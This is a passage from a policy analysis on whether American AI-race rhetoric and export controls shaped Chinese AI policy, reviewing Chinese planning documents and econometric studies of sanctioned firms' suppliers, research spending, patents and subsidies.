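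These steps harden policy in the sense that they bring more compulsion and less openness. They are also a small move towards the secrecy and technology controls that Rendall and colleagues did not yet see in AI. But the reported reasons for them are worries about the sale of a company, the leaking of secrets and the arrest of an executive, which a government could have without believing in AGI. Beijing has watched its technology companies closely for years, including during a crackdown on internet firms that began in 2020 and had little to do with the United States.

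### How Chinese listeners took the American plan

According to Samm Sacks, a Chinese participant complained during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan made it hard to argue for safeguards. Someone who proposes slower or more careful development has to answer colleagues who can now cite an official American document as evidence that the United States will not wait. Sacks's account is still the best direct evidence of how people in China received American race talk.

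The remark reached the public through an American researcher and a journalist, and the participant is unnamed. People who favour safeguards also have a reason to tell Americans that American talk is harmful, even if their difficulties have other causes. If the American plan had badly weakened their position, safety should have become less prominent in official Chinese texts after July 2025.

The American plan did not drive safety out of official Chinese policy. A month after its release, the State Council's AI+ programme still called for safe, reliable and controllable AI and for work on the risks of models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The Five-Year Plan of 2026 proposes managing AI risks throughout a system's life. It also proposes monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost exactly as Xi had requested in April 2025. Advocates of safeguards may still have lost arguments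 that these documents don't record, or might have won stronger language if relations with the United States had been better.

Beijing called for cooperation on AI instead of declaring a race of its own. At the same conference, Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for this purpose, and the Five-Year Plan repeats the proposal. The proposal was partly diplomacy, since China gains by looking reasonable while Washington talks of dominance, but it publicly committed Chinese officials to the opposite of the American position.

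In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that race language encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile moves, and makes it hard for politicians to propose cooperation without seeming to give something up. Xiao also worries that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack when neither side trusts the other. Xiao proposes three modest steps, which are exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises, and a way to communicate after an accident. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

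Both of them support the part of the weak version that concerns trust. But their arguments are not evidence that Chinese leaders changed any decision, and Xiao treats the race story as a problem in both countries, not one that came from America. Scholars and consultants who meet foreigners to discuss AI safety are also the people in China most likely to regret the loss of cooperation, so their views are little evidence of what generals or industry officials concluded from the same American plan.

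### Wide use or an early race

On the published evidence, China's main aim is to use AI widely. The AI+ targets, cheaper computing for small companies, support for open-source models and scattered investments fit that aim. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reaches the same conclusion about the Five-Year Plan. China is still competing with the United States. David Sacks also defined winning by how widely the world uses American technology, so the two governments may be competing for the same customers without either racing to build AGI.

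The more serious doubt is whether China prefers this course or has no alternative. Ng points out that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so it would make no sense for them to put everything into ever larger models. If that is the main reason, American chip controls may be keeping China out of a race to AGI, and China might join if it had plenty of chips. But China's preference for practical use seems to be older than the shortage. Loke traces it to principles that Xi set out in 2020, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips. Beijing also made the shortage worse in 2026 by turning chips away.

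Costigan warns against assuming that the Party would block AGI for fear of losing control. She thinks officials would accept it if it were useful and reasonably safe. China's restraint is therefore not a matter of principle, and its leaders could change their minds if they came to believe that AGI was close and decisive. Official support for open-source models could also end. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan stops Chinese laboratories from keeping their models closed.

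For now, closer state control of AI companies looks more like an effort to keep technology, people and ownership in China than the start of a race. Beijing has restricted what the companies may do with foreigners but has given them little of what they would need to reach AGI first. DeepSeek's main shortages were researchers and computing power, and the state's best-known contribution was 2% of a funding round. In a race, officials would send the best chips to one or two laboratories, pay most of the costs and stop the release of models that anyone can download. The existing restrictions would make it easier for China's leaders to take those steps quickly if they decided to.

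## Studies comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned firms

Official plans don't show what Chinese companies would have done without American restrictions. CSIS wrote that the chip controls prompted an "all-out, government-backed effort" at self-sufficiency, and listed the Chinese achievements that followed. Some of those would probably have happened anyway. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that Huawei's research spending rose 70% between 2015 and 2018, from 60 billion to 102 billion yuan. Washington put the company on the Entity List in 2019, and its research spending rose only 23% over the next three years, from 132 billion to 162 billion yuan. Huawei's figures alone aren't enough to tell whether the 30% rise in 2019 itself was a reaction to the listing or a continuation of the earlier growth.

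Economists try to avoid this problem by comparing sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones. Most study the Entity List because it names particular companies.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose sanctioned firms file 100 patents in the year before the listing and 150 a few years later, while similar unsanctioned firms go from 100 to 130. Judging by the unsanctioned firms, 30 of the extra 50 patents would have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the listing is 20. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

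The estimate is right only if the sanctioned firms would otherwise have grown like the unsanctioned ones, and Washington doesn't pick firms at random. Hayakawa and Yang found that it was more likely to list firms that were more productive and received larger subsidies. If the sanctioned firms would have reached 145 patents anyway, the listing added only 5. Researchers therefore check that the two groups followed similar trends before the sanctions, and often match each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one that looks similar in the data. But American officials may have listed a firm for a reason that doesn't appear in its accounts, such as a military contract or a promising chip.

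State money can distort the result in the opposite direction, making the listing's effect look too small. Suppose both groups would have reached 120 patents without the listing, but Beijing responds to it by subsidizing the whole industry, and the sanctioned firms reach 150 while the unsanctioned firms reach 130. The true effect on the sanctioned firms is 30 patents, but the method gives 20 and leaves out the 10 extra patents at the other firms. Something like this may have happened. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 research poster, reports that the Chinese competitors and suppliers of sanctioned firms also innovated more, led by state-owned firms.

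### Five estimates

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines whom sanctioned firms buy from. Hayakawa and Yang study research spending and subsidies. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) covers patents, and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers the firms' finances. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an American rule from 2007. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the papers' standard errors.

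| Study | Firms and period | Comparison group | Main estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | Chinese firms on three American control lists, data to 2023 | Other Chinese firms with American suppliers | New Chinese suppliers up 60% | 12% to 128% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and IT firms on the Chinese stock market, 2015–2022 | Matched unsanctioned firms | No clear change in research spending; subsidies up about 23% | Only the subsidy result is statistically significant |
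| Cao and colleagues | Up to 182 sanctioned firms, patents from 2006 to 2021 | Firms in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality | Statistically significant |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 sanctioned firms, 2012–2024 | Unsanctioned firms in the same industries | Revenue down 58%, assets down 36%, employment down 33% | Statistically significant |
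| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods under the 2007 rule, 2001–2013 | Importers of goods that officials dropped from the rule | Research spending up 49%, patents up 41% | 23% to 80%; 23% to 60% |

### Choice of suppliers

The supplier results are the most consistent with the cases in earlier sections. After Washington listed a Chinese firm, the firm cut more ties with American suppliers and found new Chinese ones, so its total number of suppliers hardly changed. The Chinese share of its suppliers rose by about 35%, with a range of 8% to 69%. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the supplier patterns of listed and unlisted firms were already diverging before the listing.

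The ranges are wide because the data contain only 211 yearly observations of sanctioned firms. The data also count relationships rather than purchases, and come from sources such as company filings, press releases and news reports. Part of the measured change could be in what firms disclose rather than in whom they buy from, because a sanctioned firm has good reason to stop naming its American suppliers and to advertise its Chinese ones.

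The firms also seem to have bought more from other foreign countries. Revenue at suppliers in US-allied countries rose by 14 to 17% after Washington listed one of their Chinese customers. The need to replace lost supplies explains this better than a determination to buy Chinese, since a company that mainly wanted to be self-reliant would not have turned to Europe or Japan.

American suppliers withdrew from Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75% more of these relationships than comparable American firms did, and formed about 40% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 60 to 68%, but its coefficients imply 38 to 41%.) The suppliers may have feared that the goods would be resold to a sanctioned firm, or that Washington would list their other customers next. Because unsanctioned Chinese firms also lost American suppliers,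 they had some of the same reasons as sanctioned firms to look for Chinese ones. Comparing the two groups therefore probably understates how far the controls pushed Chinese industry as a whole towards domestic suppliers.

### Research spending and patents

Studies disagree about whether sanctions reduce or increase innovation. Cao and colleagues found that sanctioned firms filed fewer patents. Zhang et al. (2025), who studied firms on the Chinese stock market from 2017 to 2022, found that sanctioned firms filed more patents and put more into research. Albertson and colleagues cite four other recent papers that found increases in some form of innovation.

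Some of these papers measure research spending as a share of a firm's assets, which can make a shrinking firm look more inventive. Hayakawa and Yang found that sanctioned firms' assets fell by about 6% while their research spending didn't clearly change. That alone would raise the ratio by about 6%. Their result mostly covers the year of the listing and the year after, and a firm may need longer than that to build a laboratory. In a second test that allowed for the different dates on which Washington listed the firms, the fall in assets was not statistically significant.

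The ratio doesn't explain why Zhang et al. found more patents and Cao and colleagues fewer. Their samples also differ. Cao and colleagues included firms outside the stock market and studied listings from 2013 to 2019, before most additions to the Entity List. Their study found that the decline came mainly from firms that had worked with American inventors before being listed, while sanctioned firms without such partners filed more patents. The average therefore depends on a sample's mix of these two kinds of firm, which might account for some of the disagreement.

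The fall in patents is weak evidence that sanctioned firms tried less hard, because a company that loses its American research partners can spend as much on research as before and still produce fewer patents. Research spending is a better measure of effort. Some of the evidence shows no change in that spending, and some shows an increase.

Studies agree more about firms in fields that supply the sanctioned ones. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) summarize their research on patents from 2000 to 2021 in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*. They report that sanctioned firms and their customers became less profitable and less innovative, but firms in supplying fields became more productive and did more original research. Cao and colleagues also found a modest increase in patents in such fields. This is what one would expect if sanctioned firms began to order from Chinese suppliers they had previously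 ignored.

Han and colleagues found that in industries where Chinese and American inventors cite each other less, Chinese firms patented more but earned less. SCCEI's *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation in China*, a Stanford brief on an earlier draft of the same research, adds that productivity and share valuations fell after two or three years. The researchers attribute the weaker performance to firms reinventing what already exists elsewhere.

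### Subsidies and financial damage

The rise in subsidies is the finding most relevant to Chinese policy, because the state sets them. Hayakawa and Yang found that sanctioned firms received about 23% more than unsanctioned firms with similar earlier subsidies. The increase went to firms for which Washington normally refuses licences. Firms whose licences it considers case by case didn't clearly receive more, but they built up larger inventories, probably because they feared tighter rules. Beijing seems to have responded to American controls by helping the firms hit hardest.

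Even so, this doesn't show that Chinese policy hardened, because the rise was a single step in the year of the listing. The comparison also can't be used to separate new money from money that officials moved between firms. If Beijing took 10 million yuan from an unsanctioned firm and gave it to a sanctioned one, the gap between them would widen by 20 million yuan while total state spending stayed the same.

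It is uncertain how much damage the state's money had to offset. Albertson and colleagues, who work at MITRE, a research organisation that serves the American government, found a fall in assets six times as large as the one in Hayakawa and Yang's study. They followed firms for longer and included private companies, which may have had less help from the state. They conclude that listing makes firms smaller but on average doesn't drive them out of business. However, they kept only firms with at least three years of data after the listing, so their sample would miss any that collapsed within a year or two.

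### The rule of 2007

The oldest case gives the clearest evidence that controls can increase Chinese research. In 2006 American officials proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. After public comments and a review, they dropped 18 categories and restricted the other 59 from June 2007. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories. Because officials chose among products, not Chinese companies, they had less opportunity to single out firms that were already advancing.

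Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90% relative to the comparison group, and imports from the whole world fell by 55%, so firms couldn't fully replace them with goods from other countries. The share of firms that reported any research spending, 32% before the rule, rose by 3.6 percentage points more among the affected firms. This modest change is easier to interpret than the headline 49% increase in research spending, which is sensitive to how the researchers treat the many firms that spent nothing. When they matched firms more closely, the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on patents was significant.

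Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patents in the restricted technologies, but from a base of about 0.02 per firm a year. The increase was about 0.07, or one extra patent a year for every 14 firms. The researchers also had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule.

China's own plans may have contributed to the increase in research. Spending on the state's megaprojects jumped in 2009, and electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest groups of restricted goods. Firms that used those goods might have done more research even without the American rule. But private firms accounted for most of the response, and a state programme might be expected to favour state-owned firms.

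If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese firms that lost access to American goods did more research even without American talk of an AI race. The rule came ten years before American officials began to talk of one.

The estimates are a poor guide to the size of the reaction to the newer chip rules. The Entity List restricts sales to named firms, while the October 2022 rule covers advanced chips for buyers anywhere in China. Researchers could compare firms that need such chips with firms that don't, much as Liu and colleagues compared products. But the firms that need them are mostly in AI, where spending rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it would be hard to separate the rule's effect from ChatGPT's.

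### Measuring the effect of words

The effect of American race talk is even harder to study this way. Washington can put one chipmaker on a list and leave its competitor off, but both hear the same speech, and so do the officials who decide on their subsidies. If a president's speech led every Chinese firm to file 15 more patents, the sanctioned firms in the invented example would file 165 and the others 145, so the difference would still be 20. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge a similar problem with the trade war, which may have affected both groups in the same direction. These studies can't show that race talk had no effect, because the method removes any effect that is the same for all firms.

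A substitute would have to compare different periods instead of different groups. Researchers could count how often American claims to dominance in AI appear each week in the People's Daily or the ministries' newspapers, and compare the counts with the dates of American speeches, American controls and Chinese decisions. If Chinese leaders were reacting to words, these mentions should increase after a prominent speech even without a new control, and firmer Chinese policies should follow more often than at other times. Researchers would have to count ordinary references to competition separately, since Chinese officials have used that language for decades.

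The order of events could still mislead. State newspapers often prepare the public for decisions that leaders have already made, so a burst of articles about American ambitions might come before a new policy without having caused it. The date of a decision is often uncertain too. The third chip fund was approved the year before it was registered, so a researcher who used the registration date would connect it with the wrong speeches. There have also been only three such funds, too few for statistical analysis.

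Older trends would also make the cause hard to identify. Han and colleagues used patent citations to measure China's dependence on American technology and found that it peaked around 2009 and then declined. Data starting in 2017 would show race talk rising and dependence falling, and researchers could easily mistake the talk for the cause of the decline.

Werner and Rendall and colleagues cite no count of this kind to support their warnings, and the five studies in the table don't attempt one. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) come closer in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They looked at how often developers copied code projects related to language models to work on them, before and after major American policy events, with American developers as the comparison group. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 on the Chinese side, or about one extra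 copy for every seven projects, and by 0.012 on the American side.

The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. This suggests that Chinese developers were responding more to the loss of chips than to general hostility, although a popular new model released in the same weeks could also have led to a surge in copying. Most of the events were controls, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of speeches. It also measures the behavior of developers, who don't set Chinese policy.

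Researchers could also compare AI with other fields in which China wants to be self-reliant, such as machine tools. American race talk is mostly about AI, so if it influenced Chinese policy, state support for AI should have grown faster than support for the other fields after prominent speeches. The controls and the commercial boom were also concentrated in AI, so the result would be hard to interpret unless the speeches came at different times from both.

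An experiment could create the missing comparison group. Researchers could randomly assign Chinese officials or policy scholars to read either an American statement about winning the AI race or a neutral text of the same length, then ask them how much China should spend on chips or whether it should slow down for safety. Random assignment would let the researchers attribute a difference in the answers to the wording. The experiment would not show what the Politburo thinks, and Chinese officials might not answer frankly or take part at all. But it could test the complaint about safeguards that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai.
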